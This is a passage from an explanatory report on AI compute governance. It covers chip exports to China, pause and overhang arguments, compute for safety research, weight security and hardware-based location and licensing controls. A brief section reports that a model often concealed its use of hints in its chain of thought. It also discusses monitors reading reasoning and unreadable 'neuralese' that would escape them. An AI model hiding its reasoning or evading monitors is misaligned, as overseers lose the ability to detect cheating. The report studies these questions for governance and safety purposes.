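The American camps disagree mainly about whether sales would slow Huawei. Huawei seems to be limited by how many chips it can make, and Chinese companies want more than that. In that case, H200s would mostly add to China's compute. A million of them would raise its total by half, and Huawei would need 2.5 to 6.5 years to make as much at its estimated 2026 rate. If Huawei had spare capacity, each H200 sold could instead take an order away from it, leaving it with less money and fewer programmers working on its software. But the Chinese government already limits H200 purchases and can protect Huawei's sales whenever it wants, which weakens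 the argument that sales would keep China dependent on American chips.

Dependence could matter more later, if SMIC and CXMT expand and Huawei begins to compete for customers outside China. Supporters of selling chips to China would argue for keeping programmers on Nvidia's software before that happens. Feith answers that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and electric cars without facing comparable export controls, so it would try to replace American chips whether or not it could buy them.

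While supply is short, selling chips to China also leaves fewer for other buyers. Each H200 uses 141 gigabytes of HBM and a share of TSMC's packaging capacity that could go into chips for someone else. Because of the shortage, American companies have bought almost everything that Chinese companies could not, so the controls have mainly changed who gets the chips. They have probably done little to slow the world's total output of AI chips.

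The two camps are closer on chipmaking tools. The administration that approved H200 sales had called for stricter tool controls in its July 2025 AI Action Plan. It is hard to get the Netherlands and Japan to agree because their companies would lose sales. Delay matters because chipmaking machines can run for decades, and any that China buys before the rules tighten will keep adding to its output. The MATCH Act could make those machines harder to repair, though, if it also restricts parts and servicing.

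## How the amount of compute and the design of hardware affect safety

More compute lets developers build dangerous AI systems sooner, but it also lets them test and monitor those systems more thoroughly. Chip design also affects safety, because it influences how models reason and how easily a thief could copy them.

### How much time a slowdown buys

If compute grew more slowly, AI systems would probably become dangerous later, and researchers and governments would have more time to prepare. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei argues that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if companies spent it on alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. He thinks slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to show the behaviour researchers need to study.

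How much a slowdown delays AI progress depends on which uses of compute it covers. On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it would delay training its latest model by at least six weeks (PBS News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that such a delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days if other research continues. Waiting 60–90 days before using each new model for AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two months.

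A slowdown in chip production would affect every use of compute at once, but it might not slow algorithmic progress much. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) found that researchers limited to eight H100s could still have developed about half of the techniques it examined from recent models. But the study counts techniques without weighing how much each one contributed, and some of the most valuable ones pay off only in large training runs.

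People who favour slowing down also disagree about how long is enough. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years. The United States' lead over China is much shorter, so he wants an international agreement.

### Compute left waiting after a pause

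The main objection to pausing the training of larger models is that it could lead to a sudden jump later. If factories keep making chips during the pause, a compute overhang builds up, a stock of hardware that frontier training could quickly put to use. The world's stock of AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, it would be about 11 times as large (3.3 × 3.3) after a two-year pause. The first new training run could then also be about 11 times as large as those before the pause, without using a bigger share of the world's chips.

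Training runs that grow fivefold a year become 25 times as large in two years. If developers halted for those two years and then resumed, they would still be behind the old trend, but they would cover much of the distance in one step, with less time to notice problems on the way. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* discusses whether progress would catch up with the old trend or only resume its old rate. Extra chips would not close the whole gap at once, because some steps have to happen in order, such as finding the faults that appear at each new scale. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* found only a partial historical precedent for this kind of catch-up, in the growth of the US Navy between the world wars.

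The size of the overhang depends on what chip buyers do during the halt. The table starts from a stock of 53 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, with sales of 33 million that year. Every row except the first assumes that performance per dollar keeps improving by 49% a year.

| Chip purchases during a two-year halt | Stock afterwards, compared with the start |
|---|---|
| Stock keeps growing 3.3-fold a year | 10.9 times |
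| Spending grows 70% a year | 6.6 times |
| Spending stays flat | 3.3 times |
| Spending halves at once and stays there | 2.2 times |
| Nobody buys new chips | No increase |

Better chips alone would produce a much smaller overhang than some people expect. At the recent rate of improvement, a billion dollars would buy about 3.3 times as much compute after a three-year pause, whereas a commenter on *Against argument from overhang risk* suggested 64 times. Most of the overhang would have to come from continued spending, which is likely during a short pause because customers would still want to use existing models and the chip plants due to open in 2028 are already under construction. The overhang objection to a pause fails if governments also limit chip production, or if the pause frightens investors enough that they stop spending.

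If countries pause AI software progress but keep building compute, ending the pause becomes more dangerous the longer it lasts. The AI Futures Project has proposed such a pause, called Plan A, for the United States and China from about 2030. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* calculates that compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If the deal collapsed in 2033, an intelligence explosion that would have taken a year without this growth could take two weeks, and in 2040 it could take less than a day. Under Plan A, each country could destroy the other's data centres if the other cheated, but Forethought doubts that a government would also give up its own, as the plan requires.

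Forethought leans towards limiting hardware first and letting software improve slowly. Governments could add chips later if that proved safer, but they would find it very hard to destroy valuable data centres. The drawback is that secret projects can steal algorithms more easily than chips.

Growing compute also makes it harder to sustain a pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) presents an illustrative model in which a country six months behind would need 12 months of secret work to catch a leader that had stopped. Two years into the pause, it would need only 5.7 months, leaving less time to discover the cheating and respond. In this example, both countries have reason to keep the agreement for about 19 months, or 32 if monitoring costs half as much.

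An overhang can also reduce risk under some assumptions. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models an 18-month period of rapid progress in which part of the danger comes from time spent running powerful models. If the developer pauses for a year at the start, while its models are still fairly harmless, it later has more compute and passes through the dangerous levels of capability faster. The probability of catastrophe falls by 4.7 percentage points from an assumed 75%, even if safety researchers learn nothing during the pause. A pause that starts after month 13 raises the risk, because a dangerous model is already running while the developer waits. The benefit of an early pause could disappear if fast jumps in capability are disproportionately dangerous, as people who worry about overhangs tend to believe.

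The website If Anyone Builds It argues in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?* that developers should not race ahead, partly because researchers are too far from solving alignment. Some people once favored racing so that the best AI systems would always need most of the world's hardware and could not suddenly multiply. But training Grok 4 took only about 1% of the world's AI compute, so a large overhang existed in 2025 even though developers had not paused.

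### Compute for safety work

Safety researchers need chips to run experiments, test new models and study how models work inside (interpretability). They compete for those chips with product teams and with researchers who make models more capable. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports one of the few published figures, an estimate of safety's share of the company's research compute during a single week. If Anthropic devoted half of its end-of-2025 compute to research, 6% of that half would be about 36,000 H100-equivalents, more than six times the size of Britain's Isambard-AI. In 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the compute it had secured by then to a team working on the control of superhuman AI, but *Fortune* reported the next year that the team never received anything close to that.

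Safety work varies greatly in how much compute it needs. Google DeepMind built Gemma Scope, a set of interpretability tools released in 2024, using about 15% as much compute as it had used to train Gemma 2 9B, one of the models the tools examine. Safeguards on a finished product can need much less. Anthropic's first "constitutional classifiers", which check conversations for dangerous requests, added 23.7% to the compute needed to run a model in early 2025. A redesigned version a year later added about 1%.

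The way chips work also makes monitoring easier, because it lets a model read text much faster than it writes. The 70-billion-parameter model from the discussion of memory needs about 1.8 seconds of chip time to write 8,000 tokens when it serves many users at once. A second copy could read those tokens in 0.22 seconds at the chip's peak speed, or about 0.6 seconds at 40% utilisation. A company could therefore have an equally large model check every answer using between an eighth and a third of the chip time needed to write it, as long as the checker wrote very little.

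Nobody knows how much safety a given amount of compute buys. Gan's model of risk ceilings assumes that half of safety learning at the usual pace needs no dedicated compute and that the other half grows with the square root of safety's share:

speed of learning = 0.5 + 0.5 × √(safety share ÷ 5%)

In the model from *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), raising safety research's share of compute from 5% to 20% would make that research only 1.5 times as fast. The extra compute could come from customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers, mostly early on, could cut an assumed 75% chance of catastrophe to 51%, or an assumed 25% chance to 14%. These figures illustrate the trade-off but are not forecasts, because the model's inputs are assumptions.

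Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose moving compute away from capability research. They roughly estimate that limiting such research to 15% of a company's compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. Companies would use the freed chips to serve customers and support safety work, so they would keep much of their revenue.

A rule like this needs a definition of capability research, and many projects advance both capabilities and safety. A tool that finds the cause of a model's deception may also help engineers make the model more capable. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, recommend counting doubtful cases as capability research, because companies would otherwise relabel their capability work as safety research. This would strengthen the limit but could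 discourage some useful safety research. Auditors would also have to check how the chips were used.

### Whether hardware favours unreadable reasoning

Many models now work through a problem in writing before they answer. People or other models can read this "chain of thought" for signs of cheating or deception. A model could instead pass long lists of numbers from one step to the next, a form of reasoning sometimes called neuralese, which humans can't read directly.

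Memory limits give developers an incentive to have models reason in internal lists of numbers instead of text. A model must read its weights from memory for every token it writes, yet each token carries little information. Llama 3 70B chooses each token from about 128,000 options, so each choice carries about 17 bits. The internal list behind that choice holds 8,192 16-bit numbers, or about 131,000 bits, which is about 7,700 times as many. A model may not be able to use all that extra capacity, but if it could reason in a tenth as many steps, it would read its weights a tenth as often, and the cache for a 32,768-token chain of thought would shrink from 5.4 gigabytes to about half a gigabyte.

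Training, however, is less efficient with neuralese, because each list of numbers depends on the one before. The chip has to work through them in order instead of processing thousands of tokens at once, which leaves much of its arithmetic capacity idle. This matters less in reinforcement learning, where the model already has to generate its attempts step by step.

Early experiments with models that reason in numbers instead of words had mixed results. In 2024, Hao and colleagues at Meta trained a small model, GPT-2, to reason in lists of numbers, using a method called Coconut. On school maths problems it needed about a third as many steps as written reasoning, but its accuracy was 34%, compared with 43% for written reasoning. On a test of logical planning, its accuracy was 97%, compared with 78%. In 2025, Geiping and colleagues built a 3.5-billion-parameter model that passes its internal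 numbers through the same layers repeatedly. On some reasoning tests it kept improving with more passes, until it was doing as much arithmetic per token as a model of about 50 billion parameters. A design like this would be attractive during a memory shortage, because it does more computation with the same stored weights.

Limits on compute could therefore lead developers to build models whose reasoning is harder to read. Forethought argues that developers with plenty of compute can make models more capable by making them larger while keeping their reasoning readable. Developers with a fixed number of chips would have to rely on better software, and might turn to smaller models that reason in neuralese. Forethought prefers limiting hardware first, but considers this a major drawback of doing so.

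Readable reasoning is useful only to the extent that it reflects what the model is doing. In a 2025 test, Anthropic's researchers put hints in questions and found that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned doing so only about 25% of the time. But monitors can still catch a model that writes out a plan to cheat, which they couldn't do if the model reasoned in neuralese (vectors rather than text). Hardware gives developers a reason to use neuralese but doesn't force them to, since neuralese makes training much less efficient and developers can choose to pay more for reasoning they can read.

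### Protecting model weights

Someone who steals a model's weights gets the result of an expensive training run and can remove the model's safeguards. A trillion-parameter model fits on about seven Rubin GPUs, so a thief would not need a large data centre to use it. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* defines five security levels, based on which attackers a developer could probably stop.

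| Security level | Attackers | Attackers' budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state hacking agencies, in routine operations | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | The same agencies, in their highest-priority operations | Up to $1 billion |

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites RAND's finding that companies may be unable to stop determined states without government help.

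Hardware can make model weights harder to copy by keeping them encrypted except where the chip is using them. Nvidia has offered this feature, called confidential computing, since the H100. The weights travel to the GPU encrypted, and the owner releases the key only after the chip proves its identity and what software it is running, so even a server administrator can't simply copy them. Zhu and colleagues (2024) found that confidential computing slowed typical language-model requests on an H100 by less than 7%. But it doesn't stop every physical attack. In 2025, researchers used equipment that cost under $1,000 to intercept traffic between processor and memory, and extracted secret keys from protected Intel and AMD processors.

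Another defence is to limit how fast data can leave the servers. Weights are huge, while the text a model sends to its users is small. Suppose a data centre sends out a million tokens a second at about four bytes each, or about 4 megabytes a second. If a thief could hide stolen data in 1% of that traffic, copying a trillion-parameter model at 16 bits per weight would take about 580 days. Compressing the weights to 4 bits would cut this to about 145 days. The defence works only if it covers every route out of the building, including people carrying storage drives.

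In May 2025, Anthropic adopted stronger security for its most capable models, including limits on outgoing data. It said these measures did not cover threats from sophisticated insiders. Keeping the most sensitive work on networks with no outside connection would give more protection. But in May 2026, Anthropic wrote that early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years, the period in which it thinks powerful AI may arrive. Researchers need constant access to models and code, so isolation would slow them down.

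### Laws based on training compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) makes the main case for regulating AI through compute. Large data centres are hard to hide, and a government needs to deal with only a few suppliers to keep chips from a buyer. Data and algorithms are much easier to copy. Because developers of leading models need so much compute, a rule based on compute can also exempt small companies and most academics.

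Several laws use the number of operations in training to decide which models need extra scrutiny.

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Main duties above it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the weights | In force since August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Report serious safety incidents; large developers must also publish safety plans | In force since January 2026 |
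| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Similar duties for large developers | Signed in December 2025, due to take effect in January 2027 |
| US executive order | 10^26 | Tell the federal government about training plans and safety tests | Issued in 2023, reversed in January 2025 |

At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation, a training run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million, and one of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million. Grok 4 used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, five times the higher threshold. Some proposals would go beyond reporting. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), for example, calls for registering runs above 10^25 FLOP and halting any above 10^27 FLOP, about twice what Grok 4 used.

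If these thresholds stay fixed, they will miss some capable models as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given result falls to a third each year, matching a 10^26-FLOP model three years later takes only about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below even the EU threshold. Fixed thresholds will also cover a growing number of ordinary models, because more companies can afford to train above them as chips get cheaper.

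Distillation lets a developer build a capable model from a larger one's answers with little training compute, so the new model could avoid rules based on training compute. *Keep the Future Human* would close this gap by adding the larger model's training compute to the smaller one's total. That is straightforward when one company owns both models, but if a developer secretly trained on answers from a competitor's model, regulators would first have to prove it.

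Models can also gain ability after their initial training. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that progress increasingly comes from later refinements and from letting models use more compute while they answer. California's law counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards its threshold, but none of these laws counts the compute a model uses to answer users. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU threshold. Generating 50 trillion tokens with it would take another 10^25 FLOP.

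In their safety policies, AI companies have tried to account for better algorithms by measuring effective compute, which includes gains in algorithmic efficiency. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that in 2025 OpenAI required new safety tests after each twofold increase in effective compute, Anthropic after each fourfold increase and Google DeepMind after each sixfold increase. If each year the compute used in training runs grows fivefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, effective compute grows 15-fold. OpenAI would then test about every three months, Anthropic every six and Google DeepMind every eight. But outsiders can't easily check effective compute, because it depends on each company's private estimate of how much its algorithms have improved.

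Raw training compute is a cruder measure, but a regulator can estimate it before a model exists. That makes it useful for deciding which models to examine first, as long as officials can also act on the results of later tests. For example, EU law lets the European Commission change the threshold as technology improves and apply the stricter rules to a model below the threshold if it is capable enough.

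## Controls and location checks built into chips

Laws based on training compute rely on developers to report it honestly, and export rules rely on buyers to keep chips where they said they would. Regulators have few ways to check either. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all depend on developers' own figures and have no independent technical way to verify them. One response is to build checks into the hardware. A hardware-enabled mechanism is a feature in or attached to an AI chip that reports on or restricts the chip's use. Simple versions show roughly where a chip is, and the most ambitious would stop a training run that broke an agreed rule.

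### Keys, signatures and seals

All these mechanisms need a way to tell one chip from another. During manufacture, Nvidia fuses a secret key into each H100. The chip can sign a message with this key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't forge one. The checker sends a new random number each time for the chip to sign, so nobody can reuse an old signature. Researchers have also proposed identifying chips by tiny physical differences from manufacturing, but Ansari notes that this needs more work.

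Attestation checks the chip's software as well as its identity. The chip calculates a digest of the software it has loaded, a short value that would change if anyone altered a single line. It signs the digest together with the random number, and the checker compares the digest with that of an approved version.

This works only if the owner can't tamper with the firmware, the low-level code that runs the chip. Secure boot lets a chip start only firmware that its manufacturer has signed, and rollback protection blocks older signed versions, which may have known flaws.

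The last building block is protection against physical tampering. A tamper-evident seal shows an inspector that someone has opened the device, while a tamper-responsive one erases the keys or permanently disables the chip. Current AI chips have weak tamper protection. Nvidia designed the H100's security for data centres where several customers share machines, not to stop an owner from tampering with the chip in a laboratory.

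### How a location check works

GPS is a poor way to track AI chips because satellite signals often don't reach inside data centres and are cheap to fake. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from an AI policy think tank, recommends measuring delay instead. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it and sends it back, and the server checks the signature and the time the reply took. No signal travels faster than light, so

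greatest possible distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond. If a chip's reply reaches the server 10 milliseconds after the server sent its message, the chip is at most 1,500 km away, because the signal had to travel both ways. Light in optical fibre is about a third slower, so a chip connected by fibre is within about 1,000 km. A regulator is safer using the larger figure, because radio signals travel through air at nearly the full speed of light. The chip is usually much closer than either limit, since cables bend and network equipment adds delay.

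If a company says its chips are in Johor, Malaysia, just across the water from Singapore, a server in Singapore can check that they aren't in China by timing their replies. A reply within 10 milliseconds rules out Hainan and the mainland, because Hainan, the nearest large part of China, is almost 2,000 km away, too far for a signal to travel there and back in that time. Checking chips from Seoul is harder because the tip of China's Shandong peninsula is only about 380 km away. A server in Seoul would need a reply within 2.5 milliseconds to rule out China, and only chips within about 250 km by fibre could reply that fast, so South Korea would need several servers.

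A slow reply says very little about where a chip is, because a chip that answers after 40 milliseconds could be 6,000 km away or next door on a congested network. Someone trying to cheat can easily add delay but can't remove it, so the check is good at confirming that a chip is in a permitted place but poor at finding a missing one. It assumes that nobody has copied the chip's key to another device and that regulators base the time limit on the speed of light. A limit based on typical internet speeds would be easier to beat with a fast private line.

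A location check doesn't show who is using a chip or what it is computing. If a Chinese company rents a chip in Malaysia over the internet, the chip will pass the check. A chip that never responds may be in China, but it may also be broken, in storage or on an isolated network. If 1% of a million exported chips failed to respond for innocent reasons, inspectors would have 10,000 false leads. Isolated networks are a particular problem because they are one of the better defences against the theft of model weights.

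*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that delay-based checks would help enforcement by producing leads and raising smugglers' costs. It recommends combining them with physical inspections, and having an independent body run the servers so that chip companies don't check themselves. But it finds significant shortcomings in the checks, which it argues policymakers have neglected.

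Estimates of the cost vary with what they include. IAPS puts a software-only system at under $1 million to set up and run for several years, while CSET calls the cost feasible but "non-trivial". The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the committee's version of the bill would cost the government about $12 million through 2031. Companies would also have costs, but the government's $12 million is about 0.5% of the $2.5 billion involved in a smuggling scheme that prosecutors alleged in March.

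### Nvidia's location software

In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, an optional tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. Reuters reported that month that Nvidia had privately demonstrated a feature that uses the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers to estimate a chip's location. The feature would work first on Blackwell chips.

On 1 December 2026, IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reported that Nvidia would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool, which had been optional. BIS, the US export-control agency, would be able to audit the results. Nvidia announced the requirement two days before Jensen Huang was due to testify to the Senate about export controls.

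This shows that Nvidia considers the technology ready for ordinary customers. It is weaker evidence that the technology would work against smugglers, who would try to avoid installing the software or connecting the chips. When Reuters asked whether Fleet Intelligence could prevent smuggling, Nvidia would not elaborate.

### Licences that run out

Offline licensing, a proposal from the research organisation RAND, would limit what a smuggled chip could do, whereas a location check only provides information. A regulator or manufacturer would sign a digital licence for a certain amount of use, and the owner would load it onto the chip. The chip would check the signature with a public key in its permanent memory, then count down the allowance as it worked. When the allowance reached zero, the chip would drop to 1% of its normal performance.

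An H100 at 40% utilisation does about 3 × 10^21 FLOP in 90 days. If each licence covered that amount, the owner would need about four a year. If a smuggler could not renew, a cluster of 100,000 chips would work no faster than 1,000. Shorter licences would limit smugglers more, but they would also make honest owners more dependent on the issuer.

Intel already sells processors with features that customers pay to unlock, so locking chip features is commercially proven. The hard part is stopping an owner from bypassing the lock. James Petrie, a researcher who works on hardware controls, has proposed putting thousands of small security blocks on each chip, each able to shut off part of the circuitry. With 10,000 blocks of 40,000 transistors each, they would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. Ansari suspects that each block would need more than 40,000 transistors once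 designers add protection against physical attacks.

### Limits on which chips may connect

Another RAND proposal, called "fixed set", would let a chip exchange data quickly only with a group of chips chosen in advance, called a pod. Connections outside the pod would be slow. Buyers could then use the chips for inference and small training runs but would find it hard to combine many pods into a cluster that could train a leading model. One version, from a BIS request for comments, limited connections outside the pod to 1 gigabyte per second.

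When each pod of 1,000 chips holds one copy of a trillion-parameter model, every chip sends about 4 gigabytes of gradient data per step. At the proposed limit, sending this data would take 4 seconds instead of 0.08 seconds. If the calculation takes 2 seconds, each step would last up to 6 seconds, three times as long as the calculation alone.

Developers could get around much of this with methods such as DiLoCo, which exchanges updates hundreds of times less often. A 4-second exchange after every 500 steps would add only 0.4% to training time. Smaller pods would restrict training more because chips would have to send data between pods during each step, but they would also hurt customers who run large models or scientific simulations. Ansari found no published analysis of which speed limit would block leading training runs and still allow such work.

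### Counting operations on the chip

Metering would let a chip report how much computation it has done, which regulators could compare with legal thresholds. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for operations, memory use, network traffic and power. Engineers use them to find faults and improve performance, so Nvidia had no reason to protect them from a dishonest owner. Ansari considers them suitable for domestic rules where operators cooperate, but too weak to verify an international agreement.

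Even an accurate count of one chip's operations can't show whether the chip was part of a large training run. A run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips takes 10^21 FLOP per chip, which an H100 can do in about a month. A university that used one chip for a month would get the same reading. Applying a compute threshold therefore also requires identifying which chips worked together and adding up their counts without including the same work twice.

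### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, would combine metering with a way to enforce rules. Petrie and Aarne (2025) propose two components in *Part II* of a three-part report on the idea. The guarantee processor is a small, separate processor that monitors the accelerator and checks whether it follows a rule. The secure enclosure is a protective casing that detects tampering.

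In the strongest design, all data entering or leaving the accelerator passes through the guarantee processor. A limit on training compute would work in four steps:

1. The parties to an agreement write the rule, and the guarantee processor accepts it only if all the required parties have signed it.
2. During training, each guarantee processor counts the operations its accelerator performs.
3. The guarantee processors exchange encrypted, signed counts and add up the total for the run.
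4. They produce a signed statement that the run stayed within the limit, or stop the accelerators before they exceed it.

An inspector would see the statement but not the model or its training data. Petrie and Aarne want the design to be open source so that rival countries can check it for hidden access. They call the guarantees flexible because the rules could change as AI changes.

The enclosure a flexHEG needs depends on its purpose. Tamper-evident seals are enough to verify what a developer has already done, provided inspectors would notice if someone broke many of them. A promise about the future requires a tamper-responsive enclosure, because a developer who decided to abandon the agreement could otherwise break the seals openly and keep using the chips.

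Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that developers would normally accept a cost increase of 1–2%, or about $300–600 on a $30,000 chip, and might accept 5% to comply with regulations. Forcing all traffic through another processor could also slow the accelerator, but Ansari notes that nobody has published a measurement of how much.

### What is ready and what would take years

Ansari rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use. None of those built into the chip is in the top category, "currently deployable", which consists of measures such as inspections, cloud companies' records and export controls. The table shows the ratings for the mechanisms that depend on the chip.

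| Rating (April 2026) | Meaning | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Software location checks, attestation with existing commercial features |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, but no working prototype | Metering, attestation of large training runs, flexHEGs, hardware licences and off-switches |
| Speculative | No clear way to build it | On-chip limits on connections, training runs that need several parties' approval to start |

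Nvidia's announcement in December suggests that basic location checks have since come into practical use. The mechanisms an international treaty would need most are still far from ready. For example, attestation on the H100 works well for a single GPU, but leading training runs use many thousands.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that it would take 1–4 years to add new security hardware to all leading chip designs, and another 2.7–3.9 years for the new chips to displace older ones in leading AI development. If chipmakers started at the end of 2026, both steps would be complete between 2030 and 2034. Retrofitted parts, such as a replacement network card, could arrive sooner. Firmware updates would be quickest and could add licensing to some chips that companies already own, but with weaker protection.

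These dates are late compared with the AI Futures Project's forecast that AI will be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027. If that forecast is roughly right, governments that want to act in time will have to use software, firmware and inspections.

Old chips would also remain useful after new ones overtook them. If the world's stock of AI compute keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, chips from before the end of 2026 will make up only about 6% of it three years later. But they will still amount to about 53 million H100-equivalents, more than 500 times what xAI used to train Grok 4. An agreement that relied on new hardware would need another way to account for these older chips.

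The mechanisms also depend on chip designers' cooperation. The United States can regulate Nvidia's exports, but it can't make Huawei install the same features. If China learns to make large numbers of advanced chips, a control that covers only American designs will matter less. Ansari therefore warns that there is limited time to introduce such controls.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

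The Chip Security Act, one of three chip measures in the annual defence bill before Congress, is mainly about detecting smuggling. The original U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) would have required location verification on exported AI chips within 180 days. A later text, which Representative Bill Huizenga offered as an amendment to the defence bill in June 2026, gives the Commerce Department more time and more choice. Negotiators may have changed some details since. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) sets these deadlines:

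| Time after the bill becomes law | Date if that is December 2026 | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 210 days | July 2027 | Commerce tells Congress which mechanisms it recommends |
| 270 days | September 2027 | Commerce proposes regulations |
| 1 year | December 2027 | Commerce issues the final rule and requires a mechanism for exported chips |
| 2 years | December 2028 | Commerce completes the first of four yearly reviews of stronger mechanisms |
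| Up to 2 years after a review | December 2030 for the first review | Commerce may require the stronger mechanisms |

The mechanism must allow reliable checks on whether someone has illegally diverted a chip to a "destination of concern", a term that includes countries under a US arms embargo, such as China. Commerce could accept regular on-site audits, regular statements from a trusted company that keeps continuous control of the chips, delay-based checks through a trusted server, or any other method that gives similar confidence. A location check built into the chip is therefore not required. The requirements could differ by region and customer.

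Companies might have to tell BIS when a check failed or they found signs of tampering, after a reasonable time to make repairs. The Commerce Department could also keep a record of where each exported chip is and who uses it. The rules would apply only to data-centre chips outside the United States. A chip already abroad would be covered only if its owner re-exported it or transferred it within a country, so smugglers could keep using the chips they already have.

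Commerce would have a lot of freedom to weaken the rule. The March 2026 committee version would have required Commerce to mandate verification "to the maximum extent practicable", while the June text limits the requirement to what Commerce's own report recommends. Commerce could also waive the rules, after giving Congress 30 days' notice, if they unduly burdened American competitiveness and other export powers had failed to solve the problem.

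Rehman, who has no legal training, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that the March version of the bill allows "periodic" inspections, which needn't be random or at short notice. If owners know the date, they can move chips back before the inspectors arrive. The June version also says "periodic", but the Commerce Department could fix the problem by requiring surprise visits. Rehman also considers the bill's deadlines much too long given how fast AI is developing.

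### The dispute over feasibility and backdoors

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor, told *MIT Technology Review* in November that Nvidia's representatives had reacted in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this," according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026).

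Foster has an interest in the bill and has nothing in writing from Nvidia, which didn't respond to requests to confirm his account. Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence is better evidence that location checks are feasible. But the industry's complaint has some basis, because asking cooperative customers to install software is much easier than guaranteeing to a regulator that a determined smuggler won't defeat it.

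Nvidia has objected most strongly to built-in ways of disabling chips. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned the company over alleged backdoors (hidden ways for outsiders to gain access) in its H20 chip. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, replied in a blog post that its chips had no backdoors or kill switches and shouldn't have any, because hackers and hostile governments would try to use them too. He pointed to the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device with built-in access for the US government, in which researchers found security flaws.

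Supporters of the bill answer that a location check is not a kill switch. IAPS describes it as a way for owners to prove roughly where their chips are, not a way for governments to spy on them. The June text says that nothing in it directs Commerce to require kill switches, mechanisms that disable chips outside a permitted area, physical changes to hardware for checking location, or measures that would seriously weaken a chip's cybersecurity.

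Under that wording, Commerce doesn't have to require a kill switch, but it isn't clearly forbidden from doing so. The later reviews must also examine ways to prevent "unauthorized use", which could revive proposals for stronger controls. A foreign buyer may therefore reasonably worry that such controls will follow a location check. A central record of every exported chip and its user would also be sensitive, since it would show a country how much compute its rivals have and where they keep it.

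These fears could cost American companies sales if buyers had a good alternative. Most buyers don't at present, because Huawei makes so few chips. The risk will grow if Huawei makes more.

### Who would hold the keys

Ansari distinguishes three kinds of attacker. Ordinary companies would mostly look for flaws in firmware or licence checks, which chipmakers can fix with existing methods. Well-funded criminal groups could attack some chips physically. States have laboratories that could probably defeat the protection on a single chip, but repeating this on thousands would be slow and expensive. A more serious danger is that a state could secretly alter the design or manufacture of a whole production run. Ansari argues that imperfect protection is enough if it makes cheating cost more than complying for companies and criminals, and leaves evidence that inspectors can find when a state cheats.

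Whoever controls a chip's licences or off-switch could also use them to do harm. A government could refuse to renew another country's licences during a trade dispute, or a corrupt official could cut off a political opponent's chips. A thief who stole the signing key could issue licences to smugglers. The risk grows as hospitals, banks and armed forces come to depend on AI that runs on these chips.

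One safeguard is to divide control among several governments. If five governments each hold a key and a licence needs three signatures, no single government can issue or block a licence. A thief would have to steal three keys to forge one, and the chips would stop only if three governments refused to sign. Requiring more signatures makes licences harder to forge but easier to block. If all five governments had to sign, any one of them could shut down everyone's chips, while if one signature were enough, a single stolen key could license smuggled chips.

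## Checking what a data centre is computing

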